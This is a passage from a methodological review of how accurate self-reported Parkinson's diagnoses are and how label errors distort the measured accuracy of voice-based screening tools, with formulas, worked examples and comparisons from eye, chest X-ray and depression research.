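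Shrestha and colleagues also review earlier, more encouraging results from the Framingham Heart Study in the United States, where every self-report that the researchers could test agreed with clinical criteria. Framingham's participants were well educated and had good access to health care. In a Dutch study, only 62 percent of self-reports matched cases that general practitioners had verified.

### Why the results differ

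| Study | People checked | How researchers checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox Trial Finder | 166 online volunteers | Video visit with a specialist | 97% |
| Fox Insight | About 165 online volunteers | Video visit with a specialist | About 95% |
| Washington registry | 106 registered volunteers | Mostly examination, UK criteria | 93% |
| Agricultural Health Study, 2002–2008 | 137 farmers and spouses | Specialist examination and records | 84% |
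| Agricultural Health Study, 2012–2017 | 451 farmers and spouses | Symptom questionnaire | 78% |
| Nebraska registry | 40 people on a state list | Specialist examination | 77.5% |
| MRC CFAS | 10 people aged 65 or over | Autopsy | 40% |
| Veranópolis | 29 people aged 60 or over | Specialist examination, 2015 criteria | 31% |

Many volunteers had already seen a specialist. In Washington, 83 percent of the sample said a movement disorder specialist had diagnosed or treated them, and in Fox Trial Finder about two-thirds saw a Parkinson's specialist. In a national poll of US patients that Kim and colleagues cite, the figure was 45 percent. Many people on the Nebraska list were diagnosed by a doctor who was not a neurologist. The Nebraska researchers confirmed 83 percent of the diagnoses made by neurologists, compared with 78 percent overall.

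The volunteers had also been ill for longer than the Nebraska entrants, who joined the list as newly diagnosed cases. The Washington patients were on average 10.9 years past their first symptoms, and only a quarter were within five years of them. The Fox Trial Finder participants had been ill for 8 years on average. The volunteers' doctors had therefore had time to correct a wrong diagnosis.

Random samples also pick up mistaken answers from healthy people. Because Parkinson's is rare, these can make up a large share of the reports even if few healthy people make the mistake. Suppose 10,000 older people answer the question, and 100 have Parkinson's and correctly report it. If one in 200 of the others says yes by mistake, that adds about 50 wrong reports, so a third of all the reports are wrong. A registry for Parkinson's patients largely avoids this problem, since people without a diagnosis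 have little reason to join. Education may matter too. People in the Veranópolis study had about five and a half years of schooling on average, and Pereira and colleagues suggest that some may have misunderstood what their doctor had told them. They also suggest that local primary care doctors may not diagnose the disease consistently.

The results vary partly because some checks were stricter than others. A neurologist on a video call only had to decide that Parkinson's was the most likely explanation, whereas the Washington panel applied formal criteria. In Veranópolis, the specialists used the 2015 criteria on people with an average age of 78, and the Scottish autopsy study found that those criteria miss many elderly patients. Strict criteria are unlikely to explain the whole Veranópolis result, because the specialists thought eleven of the 29 had no form of parkinsonism.

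In the farm study, the drop from 84 to 77.6 percent is weak evidence that self-reports had become less accurate, because the questionnaire algorithm misses some true cases. It accepted only 92 percent of 62 people with specialist-confirmed Parkinson's. If 84 percent of self-reports were correct, it would therefore confirm about 77 percent, plus any wrong diagnoses it accepted. The researchers also obtained medical records or a doctor's form for 65 people, and these confirmed the diagnosis in 59, or 91 percent. But only 23 percent of participants had agreed to release their records, and people with a firm diagnosis may have been more willing to do so.

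The same selection could have raised the result in Fox Trial Finder, where 98 percent of the members approached did not take part. Kim and colleagues assessed 63 percent of the people they tried to reach, so this problem affects their figure less, although the people they could not reach may have had less accurate diagnoses. The samples at the other end of the table are very small. CFAS confirmed four cases out of ten, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 12 to 74 percent. That is enough to show that self-report is less reliable in an elderly population than in a registry of volunteers, but not by how much.

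### Which follow-up questions help

In its 2013–2016 round, the Agricultural Health Study also asked whether a specialist had confirmed the diagnosis, whether the person was taking Parkinson's drugs, and which of six movement symptoms they had ever had. Shrestha and colleagues compared the answers with the later questionnaire for 266 people who had newly reported the disease. The questionnaire algorithm classed 75 percent of them as probable or possible cases.

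| Answer in the survey | People | Probable or possible Parkinson's |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist confirmed the diagnosis | 221 | 180 (81%) |
| No specialist confirmed it | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| Taking Parkinson's drugs | 203 | 173 (85%) |
| Not taking them | 36 | 19 (53%) |
| 5 or 6 movement symptoms | 76 | 66 (87%) |
| 3 or 4 symptoms | 73 | 59 (81%) |
| 0 to 2 symptoms | 48 | 25 (52%) |

The question about drugs and the count of symptoms separated people who met the criteria from those who didn't better than the question about a specialist, which nearly everyone answered yes. People with no recorded answer were the least likely to meet the criteria. Subtracting the rows from the total shows that only 5 of the 23 people without an answer about a specialist met them. Treating a blank as a yes would therefore keep some of the least reliable labels in a dataset.

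Keeping only the people on Parkinson's drugs would raise the share of probable or possible cases from 75 to 85 percent, but would exclude 26 of the 199 people who met the criteria. Those excluded would include patients who have not yet started treatment, who are often in the early stage that a screening tool is meant to detect.

The table probably overstates the benefit as well. The later questionnaire also asked about symptoms and treatment, so the same people, or their relatives, answered similar questions twice. A patient with multiple system atrophy who takes levodopa and has five movement symptoms could pass both times. In Veranópolis, 28 of the 29 people examined were taking Parkinson's drugs, but 20 of the 29 did not meet the criteria for the disease, so the question about drugs would have been nearly useless there.

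Symptoms that do not involve movement offer a more independent test of the algorithm. Loss of smell and acting out dreams are common early signs of Parkinson's, and the researchers had asked about both in the regular survey. Compared with people who had no sign of Parkinson's, those whose self-report the algorithm accepted had about 11 times the odds of a poor sense of smell, and those whose report it rejected had about 3 times the odds. For acting out dreams, the figures were 8.5 and 2. This supports the algorithm's classifications, although the raised odds in the rejected group suggest that it rejected some people who had Parkinson's.

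Researchers can also check a self-reported diagnosis by asking about it again. Shrestha, Kamel and colleagues (2017), in *Nonmotor symptoms and Parkinson disease in United States farmers and spouses*, removed 38 people whose answers conflicted between surveys, for example because they had reported a diagnosis in one round and denied it in the next. The analysis kept 259 self-reported cases. According to *Fox Insight at 5 years*, Fox Insight now asks patients whether a professional has changed their diagnosis since their last visit, and asks the other participants about new diagnoses every three months.

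Recent population studies seldom rely only on asking participants whether they have been diagnosed with Parkinson's. In the French E3N cohort, Hajji-Louati, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *Adherence to the Mediterranean and Mediterranean-Dietary Approaches to Stop Hypertension Intervention*, based 62 percent of the final diagnoses on medical records and the rest on the cohort's drug-claims algorithm. Berger, Karch and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive assessment of lifecourse and mortality of Parkinson's disease*, studied the German National Cohort of about 204,000 participants. They combined the self-reports with medication, treatment and time since diagnosis, which reduced 288 reported cases to 272. The answers were therefore mostly consistent with one another, but the cohort had no neurological examinations to confirm the diagnoses.

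mPower's survey also covered medication and the kind of clinician in charge, so an analyst could apply similar filters to its voice recordings.

### Parkinson's among people who report no diagnosis

Some controls in a self-report dataset have Parkinson's that no doctor has yet recognised. Unlike a wrong diagnosis, this error can occur even when neither the participant nor the doctor has made a mistake.

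The two errors also put different kinds of people in the wrong group. A wrong diagnosis usually adds someone with another movement disorder, often with obvious symptoms, to the patients. An undiagnosed case adds someone with Parkinson's to the controls. The symptoms are often slight, and only examining the controls can uncover the error.

The farm study's first check found no Parkinson's among 383 controls. Technicians trained by neurologists examined most of them, and specialists examined only 5 percent. The reviewers looked at a control's file only if the examiner suspected the disease. Very mild cases could therefore have been missed. Even if the check missed no one, zero cases in 383 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 percent.

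In CFAS, pathologists diagnosed Parkinson's in 4 of 339 brains (1.2 percent) from people who had not reported it. These four people had last said they did not have Parkinson's a median of three years before they died, so a doctor may have diagnosed some of them in between. Others may have had the brain changes without any symptoms. Foltynie and colleagues also compare the CFAS estimate from self-reports, that 0.95 percent of people over 65 have Parkinson's, with the 1.6 percent found by a European survey that looked for unrecognised cases. The countries and methods differed, but the gap is consistent with a little under 1 percent of older people having undiagnosed Parkinson's.

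Undiagnosed Parkinson's should be less common among younger controls, because it probably rises with age as reported Parkinson's does. In the 2017 analysis by Shrestha and colleagues, reported Parkinson's rose from 0.08 percent of male farmers in their forties to about 2 percent of those aged 80 or over.

A study may also attract a larger share of people with undiagnosed Parkinson's than the general population has. Fox Insight invites people at raised risk, such as those who have lost their sense of smell or carry a known genetic variant. Judging from the published numbers, the expert diagnosed Parkinson's in about two of the 38 people who had reported no diagnosis, or about 5 percent. With so few people, the true rate could be much lower or higher. *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings* describes a tool that anyone can use online. Reviewers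 examined recordings counted as the tool's false positives and saw signs of parkinsonism in several people who had reported no diagnosis. Some may have had undiagnosed Parkinson's, and others may have been imitating the symptoms to test the tool.

Some people with a Parkinson's diagnosis also answer no when asked if they have the disease. In the Framingham study, self-report missed 7 percent of the people who had Parkinson's by clinical criteria, and in a US study of older women it missed 11 percent of the cases in medical records. In Germany, insurance claims with a Parkinson's code were about twice as common as self-reports. Berger and colleagues suggest that some people do not know or understand their diagnosis, or would rather not share it, but the insurance code may also cover other diseases that look like Parkinson's. People who download an app for Parkinson's research presumably have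 less reason to hide a diagnosis.

### Which of these studies an app's volunteers resemble

Fox Insight is the closest match to mPower because people in both studies choose to join from home and report a diagnosis from a professional. If Fox Insight's result applies to mPower, a specialist would probably agree with about 95 percent of mPower's patient labels.

Fox Insight's figure of about 95 percent is probably too high for mPower. The Fox Insight participants whom the expert saw had completed questionnaires and two video visits, while an mPower participant could enrol, answer the survey and record a vowel without speaking to anyone. mPower also admitted people without Parkinson's, so a healthy person who tapped the wrong answer was recorded as a patient. The farm study's 84 percent is a reasonable lower guess, because its participants had no special interest in the disease and specialists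 examined them in person. If the true figure lies between the two, replacing self-report with a specialist's examination would correct between 5 and 16 wrong labels in every 100 patients, though specialists' own errors would remain.

The evidence is weakest for recently diagnosed patients. Ray reports that in Fox Insight, length of illness had no clear effect on overall agreement between the participants and the expert. But under one formal set of criteria, from the US National Institutes of Health, agreement was 67 percent for people diagnosed within the past two years and 86 percent for those diagnosed more than ten years earlier. Part of that difference may come from criteria that a patient can only meet after several years. *Fox Insight: Most Bothersome Symptoms in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease* (2025) analysed people within two years of diagnosis but relied on the earlier validation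 of self-reports.

The evidence on app users also comes mostly from the United States and from people who agreed to a video visit. Nobody knows how accurate the reports are among the much larger number who did not agree to one. The Fox Insight check included only about 38 people who had told the online study that they did not have Parkinson's, too few to estimate how many of an app's controls have the disease undiagnosed.

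## How wrong labels raise or lower measured accuracy

Wrong labels usually make a tool look less accurate than it is, because the study counts some of the tool's correct answers as mistakes. They can also make it look more accurate, if it flags the same people whom the labels wrongly list as patients.

### Apparent sensitivity and specificity

Let *a* be the share of labelled patients who do not have the disease, and *b* the share of labelled controls who do. The checks on self-reported diagnoses suggest that, for an app's volunteers, *a* is between 0.05 and 0.16 and *b* is probably below 0.01. This example uses *a* = 0.15, *b* = 0.005 and a voice tool whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80.

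Of 1,000 people labelled as having Parkinson's, 850 have the disease and 150 do not. The tool flags 80 percent of people with Parkinson's, or 680 of the 850. It clears 80 percent of people without it, so it also flags 30 of the 150. The study counts 710 flags and reports a sensitivity of 0.71, when the true figure is 0.80. It counts the other 290 people as missed patients, but 120 of them do not have Parkinson's and were correctly cleared.

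Among 1,000 labelled controls, five have Parkinson's. The tool clears 796 of the other 995 and one of the five, so the study reports a specificity of 0.797. The general formulas are:

Apparent sensitivity = (1 − *a*) × sensitivity + *a* × (1 − specificity)

Apparent specificity = (1 − *b*) × specificity + *b* × (1 − sensitivity)

*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives equivalent formulas from the reference standard's sensitivity and specificity. These formulas also require the share of study participants who have the disease, because the same reference standard produces a larger *a* when the disease is rare.

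*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated this effect for labels that a language model extracts from radiology reports. In one scenario, 1,000 of 10,000 people had the disease. All of them were correctly labeled as ill, but so were 10 percent of the healthy people, or 900 people. A model that made no mistakes then had an apparent sensitivity of about 53 percent. If 3,000 of the 10,000 had the disease and the labeling error rates stayed the same, the model's apparent sensitivity would be 81 percent.

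### The formula for the AUC

The AUC is the probability that a random labelled patient scores higher than a random labelled control. Either label can be wrong, so there are four kinds of pair, and the formula for the measured AUC follows from them.

| Labelled patient | Labelled control | Share of pairs | Chance that the patient scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | Does not | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | True AUC |
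| Has the disease | Has it too | (1 − *a*)*b* | 0.5 |
| Does not | Does not | *a*(1 − *b*) | 0.5 |
| Does not | Has the disease | *ab* | 1 − true AUC |

Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives the relation that Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*:

Measured AUC = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true AUC + (*a* + *b*)/2

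With *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.005, a true AUC of 0.90 is measured as 0.845 × 0.90 + 0.0775, or 0.838. A perfect tool would score only 0.92 on these labels, and a tool could exceed that only by luck or by reproducing the labels' errors. A tool that guesses still scores 0.5, so these wrong labels reduce a tool's margin over chance by 15.5 percent.

The next table applies the formula to a tool with a true AUC of 0.90, using three of the error rates that researchers found when they checked self-reported diagnoses. The calculation is for the case where no control has the disease.

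| Where the error rate comes from | *a* | Measured AUC | Score of a perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington registry | 0.066 | 0.874 | 0.967 |
| Farm study, 2012–2017 | 0.224 | 0.810 | 0.888 |
| CFAS autopsies | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The last row is based on ten brains, so it mainly illustrates how bad the problem could get. The first two rows are more realistic for volunteers and for a general health study. The same tool would score 0.06 higher on the registry's labels than on the farm study's.

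Comparing two tools on the same labels is safer. If their true AUCs are 0.90 and 0.86, the labels in the worked example would lower them to 0.838 and 0.804. The better tool would still score higher, but the gap would shrink from 0.040 to 0.034.

### When the tool and the labels share mistakes

All these formulas assume that label errors are independent of the tool's errors. For example, the tool must be as likely to flag a person wrongly labeled as a patient as it is to flag anyone else without the disease. Sherwin considers this assumption reasonable when the test and the reference standard work by different mechanisms.

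A survey answer and a voice recording can depend on the same symptoms, even though they are produced in different ways. Slowed movement, for example, may lead to a mistaken diagnosis of Parkinson's and also make the person's voice abnormal. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* warns that researchers often cannot assume that the classifier's errors are independent of the reference's errors, especially when both respond to the same phenomenon. It adds that correlated errors can raise or lower measured accuracy, and that a strong correlation can make it too high.

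Suppose the 150 wrongly labelled patients in the example have a disease similar to Parkinson's, and the tool flags 90 percent of them instead of 20 percent. It then flags 680 + 135 = 815 of the 1,000 labelled patients. The wrong labels raise the apparent sensitivity to 0.815, above the true 0.80.

For sensitivity, the outcome depends on how often the tool flags the wrongly labelled patients.

| Share of wrongly labelled patients flagged | Apparent sensitivity (true value 0.80) |
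|---|---|
| 0% | 0.68 |
| 20% (independent errors) | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.755 |
| 80% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.815 |
| 100% | 0.83 |

Measured sensitivity is too high when the tool flags people wrongly labelled as having Parkinson's more often than it flags real patients. If it flags both groups equally often, the measured sensitivity is correct despite the wrong labels.

Chavoshi and colleagues calculated how much apparent sensitivity can vary when a disease is rare. They assumed a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95 percent, and labels with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. When 10 percent of people had the disease, the apparent sensitivity could vary by 37 percentage points, depending only on how far the model's errors overlapped with the label errors. Their inputs give a range from 63 to 100 percent, and a value of 65 percent if the errors are independent.

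Undiagnosed disease among controls has less effect in a Parkinson's study because *b* is so small. With *b* = 0.005, the apparent specificity in the worked example is between 0.796 and 0.801, however the tool classifies the controls with undiagnosed Parkinson's.

Correlated errors are also harder to correct for. Researchers can use the formulas to estimate true accuracy from measured accuracy, but the standard corrections performed poorly in simulations with correlated errors in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*.

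### How a voice tool would treat the wrongly labelled

Whether the label errors in a voice dataset are independent depends on who was mislabelled. People with another parkinsonian disorder, with essential tremor and with no neurological disease would each affect the score differently.

In *Speech acoustic indices for differential diagnosis*, Daoudi, Das and colleagues (2022) recorded 25 people with multiple system atrophy and 20 with progressive supranuclear palsy, which are both parkinsonian disorders, along with 20 people with newly diagnosed, untreated Parkinson's and 150 healthy controls. Neurologists rated the patients' speech on a scale where 0 is normal. The average rating was 1.8 for multiple system atrophy, 2.0 for progressive supranuclear palsy and 0.6 for Parkinson's. A speech specialist heard a disorder in every patient with the other two diseases and in 18 of the 20 with Parkinson's.

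The problem is clearest in the held "aaah", which is also the task in mPower. Average jitter was 0.47 percent in the Parkinson's group, 0.48 percent in the controls and 0.71 percent in multiple system atrophy. The difference between the Parkinson's group and the controls was not significant. A tool that relied heavily on jitter would flag people with multiple system atrophy more often than people with early Parkinson's, so mislabelling them as Parkinson's would raise its apparent sensitivity. Daoudi and colleagues warn that some patients in existing speech collections may have one of these other diseases. In their view, researchers who ignore this possibility can at best claim to detect parkinsonism.

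The Parkinson's patients in that study were at an earlier stage than the others, which exaggerates the contrast. *Speech Differences between Multiple System Atrophy and Parkinson's Disease* (Hähnel, Nemitz and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 people with multiple system atrophy and 23 with Parkinson's, all on treatment. The Parkinson's patients had been ill for an average of 9.8 years and those with multiple system atrophy for 4.2, and the severity of their speech disorders did not differ significantly. Hypokinetic dysarthria, the typical speech disorder of Parkinson's, was also the most common type in multiple system atrophy, at 52 percent. A tool trained on patients like these might flag both diseases about equally often, and mislabeling multiple system atrophy as Parkinson's would then have little effect on its measured sensitivity.

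**Essential tremor.** Svihlik and Rusz (2026), in *Screening speech disorders in progressive neurological diseases via long-term average spectrum*, recorded 20 people with essential tremor reading a text. Speech-language pathologists heard a disorder in all 20 and rated it more severe than in 20 people with untreated Parkinson's (2.05 against 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 3). But 18 of those with essential tremor had hyperkinetic dysarthria, in which involuntary movements disturb the speech, and only one had the hypokinetic type typical of Parkinson's.

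Svihlik and Rusz then measured how each speaker's sound energy was spread across low and high frequencies. Three of the four measures separated the Parkinson's group from 306 healthy controls, but none separated the essential tremor group from the controls. A tool built on these measures would probably treat a person with essential tremor much like a healthy person, so the formula for independent errors would be roughly right. A tool that responds to any unsteadiness in a held vowel might flag the same person as having Parkinson's.

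The choice of measures matters for the parkinsonian disorders too. Svihlik and Rusz found that these frequency measures were almost unchanged in progressive supranuclear palsy after they adjusted for the severity of the speech disorder. The same wrong label could therefore raise the score of a tool based on jitter and lower that of a tool based on the frequency measures, which matters when researchers compare tools. In the simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference standard's and the other's were not.

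Label errors are closest to being independent of the tool's errors when a person with no neurological disease taps the wrong answer in a survey, because the slip has nothing to do with the voice. Age can still link the two if a dataset's patients are much older than its controls, because the tool may then flag older voices in general. Such a tool would have a good chance of flagging a healthy 75-year-old who reported Parkinson's by mistake, and the study would count the flag as correct.

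*A clinically interpretable model for Parkinson's disease* reports rare measurements for several of these groups, although its model uses MRI scans, not voices. The AUCs for separating patients from healthy controls were 0.895 for progressive supranuclear palsy, 0.881 for multiple system atrophy, 0.773 for early Parkinson's and 0.709 for essential tremor. The samples were small and the confidence intervals overlap.

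If the true AUC for early Parkinson's is 0.773 and 15 percent of the people labelled as patients are actually healthy, the measured AUC would fall to 0.732, as the formula for independent errors predicts. If those 15 percent had essential tremor instead, it would fall only to 0.763. If they had multiple system atrophy, it would rise to 0.789.

Expert and self-reported labels probably contain different kinds of errors. More than half of the misdiagnosed brain-bank donors had progressive supranuclear palsy or multiple system atrophy, whereas most of the people who wrongly reported Parkinson's in Veranópolis had no form of parkinsonism. Expert labels contain fewer errors, but those errors are more likely to involve diseases that a voice tool would flag.

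Better labels can therefore lower a tool's score. Severe speech problems in the first five years count against a Parkinson's diagnosis under the 2015 criteria, so a specialist who reviews a dataset may remove some of the patients whose voices the tool flags most easily. In the example with similar diseases, correcting all the labels would lower the measured sensitivity from 0.815 to 0.80.

### Wrong labels in training and in testing

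When errors are independent, wrong training labels make the patient and control groups more alike, but do not change which features distinguish them. People wrongly labelled as patients sound like controls, so they dilute the patient group. With enough recordings, the model can still learn the distinguishing features.

Menon and colleagues show that the measured AUC rises linearly with the true AUC, so the model that ranks people best by the wrong labels also ranks them best by the true ones. Researchers can find that model without knowing *a* or *b*. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) reaches the same conclusion, and adds that impure labels still affect learning when data are limited.

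Training on wrong labels takes more data. Menon and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far a model's AUC falls below the best possible AUC, and wrong labels multiply that limit by 1/(1 − *a* − *b*). With *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.005, the factor is 1.18. If the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, about 1.4 times as many recordings would make up for the wrong labels. With *a* = 0.60, it would take about six times as many. A cheap survey can often supply the extra recordings, which is a good argument for training on self-reported diagnoses.

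This protection applies to how the model ranks people, but not to every use of the model. Menon and colleagues found that the best cut-off for most other measures, including plain accuracy, generally depends on the label error rates. The main exception is balanced error, the average of the model's error rates in patients and controls. A researcher who picks the cut-off with the highest accuracy on labels that contain errors may therefore miss the best one, even if the model ranks people well.

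A larger test set reduces random variation in the measured AUC, but it does not remove the error caused by wrong test labels. In the worked example, where the true AUC is 0.90, a study with 200 test participants might report 0.80 or 0.87 by chance, while a study with 200,000 would report almost exactly 0.838. The larger study would also have a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value, which can make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

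A model trained on self-reported diagnoses may perform better than its measured AUC indicates. If its AUC is 0.838 on people with self-reported diagnoses, it could reach 0.90 on people with correct diagnoses, provided the label errors are independent of the model's errors and the two groups are otherwise alike.

Correlated errors also cause problems in training. If the wrongly labelled patients all have multiple system atrophy, their voices share a pattern, and the model learns it as a sign of Parkinson's. More recordings from the same source would only reinforce this mistake. Machine learning researchers call label errors that vary with the individual case "instance-dependent". *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies such errors, but they remain hard to handle in general. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates the best AUC that any model could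 reach on imperfect labels, but lists arbitrary errors of this kind among the cases its method does not cover.

Label errors are hardest to notice when training and test labels come from the same source. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, describe how this happens with knee X-rays. If the labels in a public collection miss some cases of osteoarthritis, a model trained on them will tend to miss similar cases. Those misses will count as correct on the test, while a person who spots the disease will be marked wrong.

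In one experiment, 51 high-school students judged 50 X-rays with and without help from a model. Scored against the public labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4 percent without the model to 65.3 percent with it. Three radiology readers then graded the images again and classed 23 of them as indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, which was not statistically significant. The readers often disagreed with one another, so their grades are not clearly better than the public labels, but the model's measured benefit depended on which labels the researchers used.

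### A correct label on a normal voice

A tool can also miss a correctly labeled patient, because some people with Parkinson's speak normally and their recordings contain little or nothing for the tool to detect.

Suppa, Costantini and colleagues (2022), in *Voice in Parkinson's Disease*, examined 57 early-stage patients who had never taken levodopa and 58 middle- or advanced-stage patients who were taking it. Clinicians noticed a voice problem in 68 percent of the early group and in all of the later group. The other 32 percent of the early group also met the clinical criteria for Parkinson's, so their labels were as reliable as those of the other patients.

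Suppose a tool flags 90 percent of the early patients with a noticeable voice problem and 20 percent of the others. With perfect labels, its sensitivity would be 0.68 × 0.90 + 0.32 × 0.20, or about 0.68. That is close to the 0.71 that wrong labels produced in the first example, so a reader cannot tell the cause from the score alone. A specialist's examination would correct the wrong labels in the first example, but here it would confirm the diagnoses of the patients with normal voices and leave the sensitivity at 0.68. Only a more sensitive tool or a different speech task could improve it.

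Suppa and colleagues' model still separated early patients from controls with an AUC of 0.90 on a held vowel, which suggests that it detected some changes the clinicians did not hear. But the early patients were younger than the controls, so the model could have used signs of age.

Parkinson's patients with normal voices can easily be mistaken for label errors because the tool misses them. A researcher who removed everyone labeled as a patient whose recording sounded healthy would delete some wrong labels along with many correct ones. The remaining patients would be easier to detect, so the measured sensitivity would rise even though the tool had not improved.

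### Diagnosed patients and the people a screening tool would meet

A tool's accuracy can differ between groups of people even when every label is correct. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) call this the spectrum effect in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. They note that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity when used where the disease is rare.

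One reason is that milder Parkinson's seems harder to detect from voice. In the study by Suppa and colleagues, the held vowel gave an AUC of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 87 percent for early patients, compared with 0.98 and 93 percent for patients in the middle or advanced stages before their daily dose of levodopa. People who do not yet know they have Parkinson's are likely to have milder symptoms than either group, since even the early patients had noticed enough to see a doctor.

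A reference standard can create this gap because it determines who enters the patient group. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference test finds only half of the people with typhoid and never marks a healthy person as ill. The new test has a true sensitivity of 80 percent. A study measures 80 percent if the two tests miss patients independently, but 96 percent if they tend to find the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4. In the second case, the new test must then find only 64 percent of the patients the reference missed.

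Asking people whether they have been diagnosed works like that reference test, because it finds only those whose symptoms have already led to a diagnosis. A screening tool is meant to find people who have not been diagnosed, so the equivalent of the 64 percent is the figure that matters, and a study of diagnosed patients does not measure it. Tuberculosis research has the same problem. According to *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, studies often recruit people who come to a clinic with symptoms, and sensitivity may drop substantially when the same test is used to screen the community.

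Most diagnosed patients also differ from people with undiagnosed Parkinson's in taking levodopa, which changes the voice. Suppa and colleagues recorded 31 of their later-stage patients before and after a dose. The drug improved the clinicians' speech rating slightly, from 2.7 to 2.4, but did not restore a normal voice. After the dose, the model's AUC for distinguishing patients from controls fell from 0.98 to 0.91 for the vowel but rose from 0.90 to 0.99 for a spoken sentence.

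Svihlik and Rusz note that deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat Parkinson's movement symptoms, can make speech worse. A tool trained on many patients with implants could partly learn to recognise the treatment's effects on speech, which would be useless for screening.

Specificity may also fall in a screening programme, contrary to the usual pattern that Usher-Smith and colleagues describe, and a fall is more likely if the original controls were unusually healthy. Suppa and colleagues, for example, recruited only non-smokers without respiratory disease or vocal cord disorders. *Clinical Decision Support Using Speech Signal Analysis*, a review of speech studies in neurology, found that 28 of 40 studies on Parkinson's tried to tell patients from healthy speakers, and only four tried to distinguish between diseases with similar symptoms. Research on handwriting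 has the same gap, and *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for Parkinson's Disease Detection* warns that models trained only on patients and healthy people may detect impaired movement in general. Public screening would also include smokers, people with hoarse voices and people with essential tremor, and specificity among them could be well below that measured in healthy volunteers.

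## What different labels have done to results in other diseases

In research on eye disease, mental illness and COVID-19, better labels have mostly lowered a model's measured accuracy or left it unchanged, whereas correcting independent label errors would have raised it. The cases below have different explanations, and only the eye study changed the labels while keeping everything else the same.

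### Regrading the same eye photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina. Doctors grade it from a photograph of the back of the eye as absent, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The earliest signs are tiny bulges in the vessels, called microaneurysms, which are easy to miss or confuse with dust on the lens.

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they settled on one grade. The 1,813 photographs of sufficient quality therefore had two labels, the majority vote before the discussion and the consensus after it.

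By the consensus, 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. The majority vote had found 185 of them (88 percent) and wrongly included 10 others. Individual specialists had found 74 to 82 percent of the 210.

The researchers scored three models against both sets of labels.

| Model | AUC against majority vote | AUC against consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
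| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Replacing the majority-vote labels with consensus labels lowered two scores and left the third unchanged. If the consensus is correct, the majority vote mislabeled 5.1 percent of the images it counted as diseased and 1.5 percent of the others. If those errors were independent of the model's errors, the AUC formula would give the earlier model about 0.913 on the majority labels, down from 0.942 on the consensus labels, but it scored 0.952. The final model's 0.986 is also higher than the 0.967 that a perfect tool would get on the majority labels under the same assumption.

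The label errors were therefore correlated with the models' errors. The specialists had voted "no retinopathy" on 22 of the 25 images they missed, so the signs were probably faint, and the models probably overlooked some of them too.

The choice of labels also affected how much the models seemed to improve. The final model beat the earlier one by 0.034 on the majority labels and by 0.044 on the consensus labels. For mild or worse disease, sharper images added less than 0.01 to the AUC on the majority labels, but raised it from 0.952 to 0.984 on the consensus labels. When labels miss fine detail, a model's improvement in detecting it may not show up in the results.

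Krause and colleagues trained their final model on about 1.6 million images with ordinary grades and chose its settings using 3,737 images with consensus grades. They credit this small set with much of the improvement, but they also changed the network, the image resolution and the amount of training data, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed.

The consensus is still the opinion of the same three experts who had cast the votes, and it cannot correct for what a photograph does not show. For example, diagnosing swelling at the centre of the retina generally requires a three-dimensional view or a different scan, so the specialists had to rely on fatty deposits as a substitute.

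More recent work has found much larger disagreements in chest X-rays. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists each checked 120 images from each of two widely used public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60 percent of the labels. The sample had 20 images for each of six labels, so the results do not show how common errors are in the collections as a whole. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images, usually because one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or could not tell. Some of the labels may therefore be correct but impossible to confirm from the image.

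### A questionnaire score as a diagnosis of depression

Research on detecting depression from speech often uses labels that no clinician assigned. Its standard dataset, DAIC-WOZ, contains 189 interviews with Ellie, an animated on-screen interviewer, and an extended version has 275. Organisers recruited participants through online ads and flyers and did not select them by diagnosis, according to *SIGMA* (2026).

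The label comes from the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on eight symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more counts as depressed. The counts in *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) add up to 66 depressed participants out of 275 in the extended dataset. Jouaiti and Ma also found that a classifier could do about as well on the silent parts of these recordings as on the full audio.

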